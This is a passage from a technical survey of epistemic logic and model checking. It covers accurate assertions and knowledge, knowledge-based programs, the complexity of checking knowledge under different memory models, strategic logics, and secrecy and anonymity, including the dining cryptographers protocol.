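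*Knowledge and the Logic of Local Propositions* (Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Moses, 1998) introduced a logic in which the equivalence is almost immediate. A proposition is local to agent i if i's local state determines whether it is true. According to *Modal Logics with a Linear Hierarchy of Local Propositional Quantifiers* (Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Su, 2002), i knows φ exactly if some proposition local to i is true now and implies φ everywhere. If say_i(p) is local and accurate, then whenever i asserts p, say_i(p) is such a proposition, so i knows p.

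The monitoring program in the server example has only four local propositions: "the light is green", "the light is red", one that is always true and one that is never true. "The light is red" implies that the server is down, but only the proposition that is never true implies that the server is up. So if the program's announcements depend only on the light, it can safely announce "down" when the light is red but can never safely announce "up".

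The full logic of local propositions is undecidable with two independent agents, which means that no algorithm can determine for every formula whether some model satisfies it. This does not affect the check discussed here, which evaluates one formula in one finite model.

### When the local state does not determine the assertion

A protocol can allow several actions in the same local state. Suppose the program may either announce "up" or stay silent when it sees green, and keeps no record of its choice. Its local state then does not determine whether it is making an assertion, so the proof above does not apply.

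The equivalence often holds anyway. Suppose p concerns only the present or the past, and in every situation the agent can make any choice its protocol allows. If the agent asserts p without knowing it, then p is false in some situation where the agent has the same local state. The agent could make the same assertion there, so some run contains a false assertion.

One condition can hold without the other if p depends on the action itself. Let p be "I am speaking now", and let the agent choose at random between saying this and staying silent. Then p is true whenever the agent says it, but the agent does not know p, because its local state is the same when it stays silent. *Probably Approximately Knowing* (Zamir and Moses, 2020) gives a similar example with probabilities. An agent performs an action with probability 1/2, and the fact in question is that the agent is not performing that action.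 Given the agent's local state, this fact has probability 1/2, but it is false every time the agent acts.

The two formulas can also fail to be equivalent if the run space links the agent's choice to something the agent cannot detect. Suppose the modeller removes every run in which the program announces "up" while the server is down. All its announcements are then true, but when it makes one in s1, its local state is the same as in s3, where it stays silent. The program is right by luck, and only checking the formula with K_i reveals this. Adding a variable to the program's local state that records what it is saying would restore the equivalence, but the program would then, oddly, know that the server is up from its own announcement.

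### Honest mistakes and misleading truths

Suppose the monitoring program announces "up" at green and "down" at red, so that it always reports what its sensor indicates. It passes the check for "down" but fails the check for "up", because in s3 the stuck sensor makes it announce "up" while the server is down. Another program, which announces "up" at red to hide failures, also fails the check for "up", this time because of s2.

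Both programs fail because the check requires an agent never to be wrong in any modelled run, whatever the reason. The counterexamples differ, since the program that hides failures asserts "up" in a state where it knows the server is down. But a formula that separates liars from mistaken agents needs definitions of belief and lying, which later sections discuss.

The check also passes some programs that mislead people. A program that stays silent at red asserts nothing false, but an operator who relies on it to report failures will conclude that the server is up. Another program might say at red, "The server was up when I started". Every run begins in s1, so this is true at every point and the program knows it. The operator may well take it as reassurance, though. The honest program can pass by claiming less. When it sees green, it can say "The light is green", which is never wrong because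 this proposition is local to the program.

The check is still useful when a false statement would do harm regardless of what caused it to be false. A failed check also shows what the agent doesn't know, in this case whether the sensor is stuck.

Sometimes no agent can avoid every error, so the designer has to settle for high accuracy. Zamir and Moses measure an agent's degree of belief in a fact by the probability of that fact given the agent's local state. They prove that the probability that a fact is true when the agent acts equals the agent's average degree of belief in it at those moments. The result requires the fact and the action to be independent given the local state, which holds if the local state determines the action or if the fact concerns only the present or past. So if an agent's assertions are true 99% of the time, then in at least 90% of cases its degree of belief in what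 it asserts is at least 0.9.

Such a target still allows an agent to act occasionally against its own information. In one of Zamir and Moses's protocols, Bob must fire in at least 95% of the cases in which Alice fires. Alice sends Bob two messages, each lost with probability 0.1, and then fires regardless of his reply. Bob fires if he receives at least one message, which happens 99% of the time, so the protocol meets the target. But in 0.9% of cases, both messages are lost and Bob's "No" reaches Alice, so she fires even though she is certain that he is not firing.

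A modeller can test whether an agent speaks when it should by checking the converse formula, AG(K_i p ⇒ say_i(p)). The program that is silent at red fails this check for "down". The knowledge operator is needed here because, with p in place of K_i p, the formula would require the agent to announce facts it cannot detect.

### Programs that test for knowledge

A designer can also start from the rule "if you know p, say p" and look for a program that follows it. Such a rule is a knowledge-based program, which means its tests may refer to what the agent knows. Van der Meyden's *Knowledge-Based Programs* gives the example of a muddy child who says "Yes" if it knows whether it is muddy and "No" otherwise. Halpern's *A Note on Knowledge-Based Programs and Specifications* describes a similar rule for a system that answers queries with "Yes" if it knows φ, "No" if it knows φ is false, and "I don't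 know" otherwise.

A computer cannot run such a program directly, because its definition is circular. What the agents do depends on what they know, which depends on the run space, which depends on what they do. Computer scientists therefore treat a knowledge-based program as a specification for ordinary protocols. To check whether a protocol implements it, they generate all the protocol's runs and evaluate the knowledge tests in the resulting system. The protocol is an implementation if its actions are exactly those that the tests prescribe.

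Changing only the initial states can change the implementation. Halpern considers an agent that can see y but not x and adds 1 to y whenever it knows that x is 0. The agent acts at every step if x always starts at 0, but never acts if x can start with any value.

Some knowledge-based programs have no implementation. Consider an agent that always has the same local state and follows the rule "speak if you know that you will never speak". If it stays silent forever, it knows that it will never speak, so the rule requires it to speak. If it speaks, it does not know that it will never speak, so the rule requires silence. Van der Meyden's version is a one-line program that sets a bit to 1 if the agent knows that the bit will never be 1.

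Other rules have several implementations. In another of van der Meyden's examples, a robot moves forward along a line one position at a time and has to stop in a goal region, which consists of positions 2, 3 and 4. Its sensor can be off by one in either direction. The rule is to halt if the robot knows that it is in the goal region.

- A cautious implementation halts only at a reading of 3, which means that the position is 2, 3 or 4. A reading of 4 is not enough, because this robot may pass through the goal region without ever reading 3 and reach position 5.
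- A bolder implementation halts at a reading of 3, 4 or 5. At position 4 the sensor always gives one of these readings, so the robot never reaches position 5. A reading of 4 or 5 therefore does tell it that it is in the goal region.

Both robots halt exactly when they know that they are in the goal region, but only the bolder one is sure to stop there.

*Knowledge-based programs* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1997) gives a condition that guarantees a unique implementation and covers many programs of interest. In van der Meyden's lecture, three conditions together are enough to guarantee one: the tests do not refer to the future, the agents always know the time, and no condition on whole runs rules out a history that the protocols allow. The rule about never speaking refers to the future, and the robot does not know the time, so neither case meets all three conditions.

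When these conditions hold, a tool can construct the implementation step by step, since what agents know at a given time depends only on what they did earlier. Huang and van der Meyden (2013), in *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics*, added this method to MCK:

1. Start with the set of initial states.
2. Evaluate each knowledge test in the current set, and replace it with a condition on variables that the agent can observe.
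3. Run one step of the resulting program from every state in the set. This gives the set for the next time step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the program ends.

In the puzzle with Alice and Bob, their father's announcement leaves three initial states: both are muddy, only Alice is, or only Bob is. Alice knows whether she is muddy only if she sees that Bob is clean, so in the first round her test becomes "Bob is clean" and his becomes "Alice is clean". In the second round, a child who sees mud on the other must be muddy if the other said "No" and clean if the other said "Yes". In every state, both children now know whether they are muddy, so both say "Yes".

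### Deciding as soon as the agents know

The 2025 paper *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* uses MCK to check whether agents could agree sooner than existing protocols allow. Each of n agents proposes a value, and up to t of them may crash. The agents that have not crashed must all decide on the same value in the same round, and at least one agent must have proposed it.

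Moses proves that agents who can act only simultaneously need common knowledge of every precondition of the action. In the knowledge-based program for this problem, the agents therefore wait until the working agents have common knowledge that someone proposed a particular value. If there are several such values, they choose the lowest. The exact condition is slightly weaker than common knowledge, because an agent may not know whether it is faulty.

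In FloodSet, a textbook protocol, every agent sends all the values it has seen to everyone else in each round, and decides on the lowest after t + 1 rounds, where t is the maximum number of crashes. Checking the protocol with MCK showed that three agents with up to two crashes could decide after two rounds instead of three. In general, n − 1 rounds are enough for n agents if t is at least n − 1. If no agent crashes in one of those rounds, all the remaining agents have seen the same values by the end of that round. Otherwise, at least one agent crashes in every round, which leaves at most one agent, so no disagreement is possible.

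MCK's synthesis produced the same stopping rule in every case it could complete, and a later proof covers all values of n and t. FloodSet's decisions are correct, so checking their accuracy would not have revealed the delay.

The paper also considers a version in which agents count the messages they receive in each round, including their own. An agent that receives only its own message can decide immediately, because all the others must have crashed. A count of two does not by itself allow an earlier decision, and remembering the previous count as well brings no further improvement.

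MCK could handle only a few agents. The table shows running times for two possible values, with a time limit of ten minutes.

| Agents | Maximum crashes | FloodSet: checking | FloodSet: synthesis | With counts: checking | With counts: synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.2 s | 1.0 s | 0.4 s | 2.4 s |
| 4 | 2 | 2.1 s | 8.2 s | 23 s | 121 s |
| 4 | 4 | 3.3 s | 340 s | 28 s | over limit |
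| 5 | 2 | 35 s | 162 s | over limit | over limit |
| 5 | 5 | 72 s | over limit | over limit | over limit |
| 6 | 2 | over limit | over limit | over limit | over limit |

In earlier tests, many of the runs that exceeded the limit ran for as long as two days without finishing. For a more elaborate protocol by Dwork and Moses, checking whether agents decide as soon as they have the required knowledge exceeded the limit with only three agents. Checking that the protocol meets its requirements, which are stated without knowledge operators, took two minutes and five seconds with five agents. MCK could use a SAT solver for this check but not for the first, which involves common knowledge.

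The paper recommends using synthesis on very small cases to find a candidate stopping rule, then using model checking to test it on slightly larger ones. Someone still has to prove by hand that the rule works for any number of agents.

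## How memory and strategy affect whether knowledge can be checked

The amount of computation needed to check a claim about knowledge depends mainly on what the agents remember. If they see only the present, a model checker can label the states as described earlier. If they remember everything, the computation grows steeply each time a formula switches from one agent's knowledge to another's. In this case, no algorithm gives the right answer for every system when the claim is about common knowledge or about teams that plan together.

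### Three kinds of local state

Researchers mostly use one of three local states:

- Under observational semantics, the local state is the agent's current observation.
- Under clock semantics, it is the current observation and the number of steps since the start.
- Under perfect recall, it is the list of all the agent's observations so far.

The clause for K_i φ stays the same, but the agent can tell more points apart as its local state grows.

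A small fault-diagnosis system shows the difference. When someone switches on a machine, its light is off. The light comes on after one step in a healthy machine and after two in a faulty one. Startup takes two steps in both cases, and the light then stays on.

| Machine | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | start (off) | h1 (on) | h2 (on) |
| Faulty | start (off) | f1 (off) | f2 (on) |

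Suppose the machine is healthy, two steps have passed, and a program sees only the light.

| Program's local state | States it cannot rule out | Knows that startup is over? | Knows that the machine is healthy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation | h1, h2, f2 | no | no |
| Observation and clock | h2, f2 | yes | no |
| Perfect recall | h2 | yes | yes |

The clock rules out h1, which occurs only at step 1. Perfect recall also rules out f2, because the program remembers that the light was already on at step 1.

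If the machine is faulty, a program with a clock knows this only at step 1, when the light is off but a healthy machine's light would be on. At step 2 the program can't tell f2 from h2, so it no longer knows the machine is faulty, though a program with perfect recall still does.

The example is based on a five-state system in *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* (Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano, 2024), which also covers an asynchronous form of perfect recall. Under asynchronous recall, an agent notices a step only if its observation changes. Such a program records only "off, on" in both machines, so without a sense of time, its memory never lets it find out whether the machine is faulty.

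Each local state in the table contains everything in the one above it. An agent that knows an ordinary fact with less memory therefore also knows it with more, as long as everyone's behaviour stays the same. MCMAS uses observational semantics, so an agent that passes its check of AG(say_i(p) ⇒ K_i p) would also pass with perfect recall. An agent that fails may pass once it has a memory. A finding that someone does *not* know a fact carries over from more memory to less, but not always from less to more, because an eavesdropper who learns nothing from any single message may still learn a secret from all of them together.

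### The powerset construction

With perfect recall, an agent's list of observations grows at every step, so there are infinitely many local states and a model checker cannot label them one by one. It can instead replace each list with the agent's information set, which is the set of states the system could be in given those observations.

To update the set, the checker collects every state the system can reach in one step from a state in the old set, then removes those that do not match the new observation. In the server example, the program starts with {s1}, since every run begins there. The system can stay in s1 or move to s2 or s3. If the next light is green, the new set is {s1, s3}, and further green lights leave it unchanged. If the light is red, the set becomes {s2} and stays that way. Memory therefore helps this program only at the first moment, when it knows that the server is up.

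The powerset construction builds a new model in which each state combines a state of the old model with every agent's information set. In the new model, the program knows that the server is down exactly if the server is down in every state of the program's information set, so the checker no longer needs the history.

The drawback is that the new model can be much larger. A system with n states has 2^n sets of states, so with one agent the new model can have up to n × 2^n states. For the server example the limit is 24 states, although only four of them occur. For a system with 100 states the limit is more than 10^32.

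However, the checker can avoid storing this model by following one run at a time and keeping only the current state and the current information sets, which take one bit per state and agent. If any run violates the formula, then some run of limited length that ends in a loop does too, so the checker can stop at that limit, using a short binary counter to track the length. The problem is therefore in PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the input. The running time can still be exponential.

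### Switching between agents

To check a formula such as K_T K_P down, "the technician knows that the program knows that the server is down", the checker needs the program's information set after every history that the technician cannot rule out. The current state does not determine this set. In the server example, the program's information set in state s1 is {s1} at the start and {s1, s3} later. For the technician, the checker must therefore record not just an information set but a set of pairs, each consisting of a state and an information set of the program.

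With ten states, the program has at most 1,024 information sets, each of which takes ten bits to store. A state and an information set can be paired in up to 10,240 ways, so storing a set of these pairs takes up to 10,240 bits. A third level, for what the program knows about the technician's knowledge of its own knowledge, could take more than 10^3,000 bits.

Alternation depth is the number of such levels a formula needs. It is the largest number of nested blocks of knowledge operators in which each block belongs to a different agent from the block around it. K_P p has depth one and K_T K_P p has depth two. K_P ¬K_P p has depth one because the agent stays the same. The program has the same information set in all the histories it cannot tell apart, so the checker needs no further level to determine what the program knows about its own knowledge. Operators side by side do not add depth either,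 so K_T p ∨ K_P p also has depth one.

Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano show that the powerset construction can remove one level of alternation at a time, though each removal makes the model exponentially larger. The checker repeats this until one level is left, and handles that level without storing the model. For alternation depth k, this takes k − 1 exponentials of memory, or (k−1)-EXPSPACE. Memory use is therefore polynomial for depth one, exponential for depth two and doubly exponential for depth three. Without a limit on the depth, no fixed number of exponentials is enough.

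For about twenty years researchers did not know whether a better algorithm could reduce this computation. Bozzelli and colleagues proved that none can, using a puzzle about covering a grid with coloured tiles so that neighbouring edges match. The grid's rows are k − 1 exponentials long, and deciding whether a solution exists is known to take that much memory. They translated the puzzle into a small two-agent model and a formula of depth k. The formula depends only on k, so the difficulty comes from the model.

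Common knowledge has no limit on its depth, and model checking it with perfect recall is undecidable. The 1999 proof needs the operator *until*. If formulas can refer only to a fixed number of steps ahead, model checking with common knowledge is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is in PSPACE and at least as hard as every other problem there.

The table gives the worst-case complexity of checking each class of formulas, as a function of the size of an explicit model. Branching-time formulas use operators such as AG, and linear-time formulas describe a single run.

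| Local state | Formulas | Branching time | Linear time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation | any, including common knowledge | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| Observation and clock | any, including common knowledge | between PH and PSPACE | PSPACE-complete |
| Perfect recall | depth one: "i asserts p only if i knows p" | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Perfect recall | depth two: "i asserts that j knows p only if i knows that j knows p" | EXPSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
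| Perfect recall | depth k | (k−1)-EXPSPACE-complete | (k−1)-EXPSPACE-complete |
| Perfect recall | with common knowledge | undecidable | undecidable |

The two examples about assertions can be easier to check than the table indicates. If an agent with perfect recall observes its own assertions, its local state determines them, so the modeller can use the accuracy check from the previous section instead. This reduces the depth of both formulas by one, so polynomial memory is enough even for the second.

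The entry for branching time with a clock is uncertain because the exact complexity still seems to be open in late 2026. Huang and van der Meyden announced in 2010 that this case was PSPACE-complete, but their proof shows only that it is at least as hard as every level of the polynomial hierarchy (PH). PH is a series of classes that starts with NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to verify, and lies within PSPACE. Bozzelli and colleagues corrected the PSPACE-completeness claim, which they had repeated in an earlier version of their paper.

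A clock makes checking harder because the set of states an agent considers possible changes over time and can take very long to repeat. Suppose a system runs in one of three hidden cycles, with lengths 3, 5 and 7. An agent that sees only a clock must consider a different set of states at each step, and the sequence of sets repeats only after 105 steps. Adding a cycle with a new prime length multiplies this number by that length.

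Model checking also has higher complexity when measured by the length of an input program, as in MCMAS. The number of states can double with each variable, so an algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states can be exponential in the length of the program. By this measure, model checking is PSPACE-complete even for branching-time formulas and agents without memory. Perfect recall can raise the complexity by up to one more exponential. Tools that use decision diagrams often do much better than these bounds in practice, but the worst case remains.

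### Formulas about the past

These results all cover formulas about the present and the future. Fault diagnosis often needs the past as well, because an observer has to work out that a fault *has occurred*. In *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past*, Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026) express diagnosability with a time limit as a formula that requires the observer to know about any fault within D steps.

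In one of their systems, the observer normally sees a steady signal, which a fault interrupts for one step. With perfect recall, the observer knows about the fault at once and never forgets it. Another system is diagnosable, but the signal that reveals a fault can take arbitrarily long to appear, so no number D is large enough for every run.

With several observers, it may be enough for one of them to be able to tell whether a fault occurred. Suppose a device tests itself at startup, reports a success on one of two channels, and stays silent after a failure. Two observers each listen to a different channel. An observer who hears the report knows that there was no fault. But if the test fails, neither observer ever knows whether there was a fault, because a success could have been reported on the channel they don't hear.

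These requirements all have depth one. Checking a depth-one formula takes only polynomial memory if its temporal operators all refer to the future. In July 2026 Bollig and colleagues proved that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete when past operators are allowed, even with a single agent and a single knowledge operator. Information sets are no longer enough, because two histories can end in the same state although p was true earlier in only one of them. The checker again has to store pairs, each made up of a system state and a record of the relevant past. The number of possible records can grow exponentially with the length of the formula.

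Their proof that this complexity is unavoidable also uses tiles. The model prints a grid row by row and numbers the cells in each row. It may also tag two cells, but the agent cannot see the tags. At the end, the formula requires the agent to know that if the tagged cells are directly above each other, their colours match. The agent cannot rule out any placement of the tags, so it knows this only if all such pairs match. One knowledge operator therefore checks the whole grid, and the past operators find the tags and compare the cell numbers.

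Simple diagnosis doesn't need this much memory. To check whether the observer eventually knows that a fault has occurred, the modeller can add a hidden variable that switches to "yes" at the first fault and stays there. The formula then refers only to the variable's present value, and polynomial memory is enough. The higher memory requirement matters for formulas that compare many details of the past. The complexity of checking formulas with past operators and greater alternation depths is an open question.

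### What a team can achieve

So far the agents' protocols have determined the run space. A designer may instead want to know whether some agents *could* reach a goal, whatever the other agents do. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) expresses this with the operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ *always* φ means that the team A has a joint strategy that keeps φ true forever.

A realistic strategy must be uniform, meaning that an agent takes the same action in all situations it cannot tell apart. Suppose the monitoring program in the server example can restart the server or leave it alone, and must restart it exactly when it is down. When the light is green, the program should do nothing in s1 and restart the server in s3. Each state has a right action, but the program doesn't know which one it is, so no uniform strategy works. Arias, Jamroga and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic (Timed) Computation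 Tree Logic*, use the knowledge operator to express uniformity as the condition that the agent always knows which action it is about to take.

The cost of checking ATL depends on what the agents see and remember:

| What the agents see | No memory | Perfect recall |
|---|---|---|
| The whole global state | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Only their own observations | Δ2P-complete | undecidable |

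If agents see everything, the checker can work backwards from the goal. It finds the states from which the team can force the goal in one step, then in two, and so on. Memory doesn't change what the team can achieve, because the current state already contains everything relevant. This method fails with incomplete information, because an agent must take the same action in all states that look the same to it, even if that action is right in only some of them.

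For agents without memory, a uniform strategy is a list with one action for every local state. The checker can guess such a list, remove all transitions that do not fit it, and run an ordinary temporal check on what remains. Verifying a guess is quick, but with two actions and 30 local states there are more than a billion lists. A formula with one strategy operator inside another needs several such searches. This puts the problem in Δ2P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time by an algorithm that can look up the answers to NP problems.

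Arias and colleagues prove that model checking a richer logic has the same complexity for these agents. Unlike ATL, this logic can express, for example, that an agent has a strategy that leaves open whether p ever becomes true.

### Why perfect recall makes strategies undecidable

Perfect recall allows infinitely many strategies, because an agent can act differently after every history. The original paper on ATL stated that model checking is undecidable when agents have perfect recall and imperfect information, citing unpublished work by Yannakakis. Dima and Ţiplea (2011) supplied the missing proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*.

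Their proof uses Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write on an unlimited tape. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to tell for every Turing machine whether it will ever halt. Dima and Ţiplea turn any such machine into a three-agent game in which agents 1 and 2 can avoid an error state forever exactly if the machine never halts. An algorithm for model checking ATL in this setting would therefore solve the halting problem.

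The tape is spread over many possible runs, because the game has only finitely many states and so no single state can hold it. Each run stores one cell, with a separator run between the runs for neighbouring cells. Agent 3 chooses which run the game follows, so the strategy of agents 1 and 2 has to work in all of them.

Agent 1 sees a signal whenever the game sets up a new cell, and agent 2 sees one whenever the game sets up a new separator. They see nothing else. The run for the second cell and the run for the separator to its right contain the same signals for agent 1, so agent 1 cannot tell the two runs apart. Likewise, agent 2 cannot tell the run for a separator from the run for the cell to its right.

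Suppose the head is on the second cell and has to move right:

1. In the run for the second cell, agent 1 can avoid the error state only by an action that names the move and the machine's new internal state.
2. Agent 1 must take the same action in the run for the separator, which stores this information there.
3. In the separator's run, agent 2 can now avoid the error state only by repeating the action.
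4. Agent 2 must do the same in the run for the third cell, which puts the head on that cell.

For a move to the left, the two agents swap roles. If the machine halts, they have no correct action left.

Perfect recall is essential because the agents tell the cells apart by the signals they remember, and the tape can have any number of cells. The runs form a chain in which each run is indistinguishable from the next to agent 1 and agent 2 alternately, and common knowledge is defined by the same kind of chain. Because the strategies are easy to compute, Dima and Ţiplea attribute the undecidability mainly to the agents' incomplete information. Their construction also works if the team must know from the outset which strategy will succeed.

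### Ways back to decidability

The most direct remedy is to limit memory. If each agent's memory is a finite-state machine, the modeller can include it in the agent's local state and use the methods for agents without memory. If the number of agents is fixed, checking knowledge then stays in the same complexity class as without memory. An agent can also remember a window of the last n steps, but the number of possible windows grows exponentially with n. A strategy that works with limited memory also works for agents with perfect recall, who can ignore the rest of what they remember. If the checker finds no strategy, the window may have been too short.

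Another remedy is to require hierarchical information, which means that the agents can be ordered so that each one sees everything the next one sees. This rules out the game above, where agents 1 and 2 each see a signal that the other does not. Model checking strategies with perfect recall is then decidable, although each level of the hierarchy can still add another exponential to the computation required.

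The problem is also decidable for broadcast systems, where agents may start with private information but everything they do afterwards is public. Many card games work this way, with hidden hands and open bids. All agents see the same actions, so they cannot build up separate private histories like those that encode the tape in the proof.

Another condition studied for knowledge without strategies is no learning. An agent does not learn if it never comes to distinguish histories that it could not tell apart earlier. Bozzelli and colleagues were apparently the first to study how this condition affects model checking. If agents also have perfect recall and notice every step, two histories look the same to an agent exactly when they are equally long and their first states look the same to it. The checker then only has to track which states the system could have reached by now from each initial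 state, so polynomial memory is enough, even for common knowledge.

But the condition is very restrictive. The monitoring program in the server example violates it as soon as the light turns red, because the program can then rule out s1. If there is only one initial state, agents that notice every step and do not learn all have the same knowledge at all times, so nested knowledge adds nothing.

The method fails for agents that do not learn and notice only changes in their observations, because one agent may have seen more changes than another. Bozzelli and colleagues could not determine the computational complexity of this case, or even whether common knowledge is decidable. Both questions still seem to be open.

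### Adding probabilities

Once probabilities matter, the problem can be undecidable even with a single agent. Suppose an agent with perfect recall wants to reach a goal with a probability above 1/2, in a system that is partly random and that the agent can only partly observe. No algorithm can decide for every such system whether the agent has a strategy that achieves this.

Undecidability also arises for degrees of belief, which the previous section defined as the probability of a fact given the agent's local state, even when there is no strategy to choose. Suppose a system displays a random letter at each step and changes its hidden state with probabilities that depend on the letter. No algorithm can decide in general whether an agent that remembers all the letters can ever reach a degree of belief above 1/2 that p is true. The powerset construction works because a finite system has only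 finitely many sets of states. With probabilities, the checker would have to track how likely each state is, and there are infinitely many ways to distribute probability over even two states.

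## Secrecy and anonymity as limits on what an observer knows

A common aim in computer security is to keep somebody from knowing something. For example, a voter may want to keep her vote secret, and a whistleblower may want to remain anonymous. The clause for K_i turns such aims into formulas that a model checker can test. If a formula is false, the counterexample is a run that ends in a state where the observer knows the secret.

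### Secrecy and opacity

The simplest requirement is opacity, which means that an observer o never knows that a secret is true:

> AG ¬K_o secret

Suppose the owner of the server wants to hide failures from a customer who sees only the light. The light is red in s2, so the customer knows that the server is down, and the secrecy requirement is not met. It would be met if the sensor jammed at every failure, because the light would then always be green.

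Bollig and colleagues adapt the formula to past secrets, so that the observer never knows that a secret event has occurred. The observer may still know that the event has not occurred, and a designer who wants to hide this too has to add ¬K_o ¬secret.

Observers can also learn secrets by reasoning from data they are allowed to read. Koleini, Ritter and Ryan (2013), in *Verification of agent knowledge in dynamic access control policies*, describe a conference system that shows Alice how many papers each reviewer has. It also shows her which papers Bob is reviewing, but leaves out any that she wrote. If Bob has five papers and Alice sees only four, he must be reviewing one of hers. The formula that rules this out is

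> AG(reviewer(p, Bob) ⇒ ¬K_Alice reviewer(p, Bob))

where p is Alice's paper. Koleini and colleagues translate access rules into an interpreted system and check such formulas with MCMAS. When an agent gains permission to read a fact, their model copies the fact into the agent's local state, and the clause for knowledge takes care of the reasoning. Some earlier tools counted an agent as knowing only what it had read or changed, so they could not detect this kind of leak.

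A stricter requirement is to hide everything about an agent. In *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*, Halpern and O'Neill say that agent j maintains total secrecy with respect to agent i if every local state of i can occur together with every local state of j, so i can never rule out any state of j. They prove that this is equivalent to i never knowing any fact local to j, except facts that are true at every point.

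In the server example, the technician's local state is "up" or "down" and the program's is "green" or "red". Total secrecy would require all four combinations to be possible, but "up" and "red" never occur together. The program therefore knows that the technician's state is "down" when the light is red, and the technician knows that the light is green when the server is up. Total secrecy between two agents is always symmetric.

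Total secrecy is impossible if the agents know the time, because i can rule out any state that j could be in only at some other time. Halpern and O'Neill give two weaker definitions:

- Under synchronous secrecy, i cannot rule out any state that j could be in at the current time.
- Under run-based secrecy, i cannot rule out that j is in any given state at some time in the current run, whether past, present or future.

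The two are equivalent if both agents know the time and have perfect recall. Without perfect recall, i could find out today what state j will be in tomorrow and forget it overnight. Synchronous secrecy might still hold even though i learned the secret. Halpern and O'Neill therefore recommend proving secrecy for agents with perfect recall, since a designer cannot rely on an attacker to forget.

These definitions consider only what is possible, so they allow some serious leaks. In one of Halpern and O'Neill's examples, Bob types a randomly chosen word and the system shows it on Alice's screen. Occasionally a cosmic ray hits the system, and Alice sees a random word instead. Bob maintains synchronous secrecy because Alice can never rule out any word. But if there are 1,000 words and a cosmic ray hits 1% of the time, seeing a word on her screen raises the probability that Bob typed it from 0.1%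 to about 99%.

Probabilistic synchronous secrecy rules this out. It requires that what i has seen not affect the probability i assigns to any state of j at a given time. Claude Shannon's 1949 definition of secrecy in cryptography rests on the same idea, that seeing the public data should not change the probability of any secret.

### Degrees of anonymity

Anonymity hides who performed an action. Halpern and O'Neill, in *Anonymity and Information Hiding in Multiagent Systems*, define several degrees of anonymity for an agent i who performs an action a, relative to an observer j. Here, "performs" means that the agent has already performed the action or will do so later in the run.

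| Anonymity | Requirement |
|---|---|
| minimal | j never knows that i performs a |
| total | if i performs a, j considers it possible for every agent except j to be the one who does |
| up to a set | the same, but only for the agents in a given set |
| k-anonymity | the same, for at least k agents, who may differ from run to run |
| α-anonymity | if i performs a, j's probability that i does so is below α |
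| strong probabilistic | if i performs a, j considers every agent in a given set equally likely to do so |
| conditional | once j knows that someone other than j performs a, j's probability for i is what it was beforehand, given only that fact |

Total anonymity implies minimal anonymity if there are at least three agents and only one of them performs the action. As Halpern and O'Neill point out, a student with only one roommate can't leave dirty dishes anonymously.

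Even total anonymity may be of little use. With 102 agents, the observer could be 99% sure that i performed the action and assign a probability of 0.01% to each of the 100 others. Limiting the probability that the observer assigns to i does not fully solve this problem. Suppose Alice assigns a probability of 10% to Bob and 0.09% to each of 1,000 other people. Bob's action is 0.11-anonymous, but he is still the prime suspect by a wide margin.

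We often can't reasonably expect all suspects to be equally likely. If somebody gives five million dollars to Cornell University, people will suspect rich donors with ties to Cornell, whatever the university does. Conditional anonymity requires only that observers learn nothing more about the donor's identity than they can infer from the fact that somebody donated. It doesn't guarantee minimal anonymity, because if only one person could have made the donation, everyone knows who it was.

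A more general version lets the designer specify which facts observers are allowed to learn. This is useful for elections, where the result can reveal votes. If a candidate wins unanimously, everybody knows how everyone voted. The designer can therefore require only that observers learn no more about a vote than the published result implies.

Coercion-resistance is stricter. *Epistemic Approaches to Security Protocol Verification* describes it as the requirement that a voter cannot let a coercer know how she voted, even if she cooperates. It concerns strategies as well as knowledge, since it must hold whatever the voter does to prove her vote.

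### The dining cryptographers

David Chaum's dining cryptographers protocol (1988) is the standard test case for anonymity. Three cryptographers learn after dinner that someone has paid the bill. They want to find out whether it was their employer or one of them, without revealing which of them it was. Each diner tosses a coin and shows it only to the neighbour on the right, so everyone sees two coins. All three then announce whether their two coins are the same or different, but a diner who paid says the opposite of the truth.

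If the employer paid, the number of "different" announcements is even, because a trip around the table and back to the first coin switches between heads and tails an even number of times. If a diner paid, that diner reverses their announcement, so the number is odd.

Suppose diner 2 paid, coins 1 and 2 landed heads, and coin 3 landed tails.

| Diner | Own coin | Other coin seen | Truth | Announcement |
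|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | tails (coin 3) | different | different |
| 2 (paid) | heads | heads (coin 1) | same | different |
| 3 | tails | heads (coin 2) | different | different |

Three is odd, so everyone knows that one of the diners paid. Diner 1 knows that it was diner 2 or diner 3, but cannot see coin 2:

- If coin 2 is heads, diner 2 saw two heads and still said "different", so diner 2 paid.
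- If coin 2 is tails, diner 2 told the truth. Diner 3 then saw two tails and still said "different", so diner 3 paid.

Diner 1 has the same local state in both cases, so diner 1 does not know who paid. Diner 3 cannot tell whether diner 1 or diner 2 paid, because diner 3 cannot see coin 1.

The argument extends to any number of diners. Suppose diner 4 paid and diner 1 also suspects diner 7. If diner 7 had paid instead and coins 4, 5 and 6 had landed the other way up, every announcement would have been the same. Diner 1 sees none of these coins, and so can't tell whether diner 4 or diner 7 paid.

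If the coins are fair, the protocol also provides conditional anonymity. In an example by Halpern and O'Neill, one of the three diners is known to be generous and the other two thrifty. If a diner paid, the probability that it was the generous one is 0.8, and the probability for each thrifty diner is 0.1. An outsider who learns that a diner paid should still assign these probabilities. A thrifty diner who did not pay should assign 8/9 to the generous diner and 1/9 to the other thrifty one.

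A biased coin would break this guarantee. If coin 2 lands heads 90% of the time and diner 1 initially considers the other two equally likely to pay, diner 1 is now 90% sure that diner 2 paid. Diner 1 still does not *know* who paid, so checking the knowledge formula would not reveal the leak.

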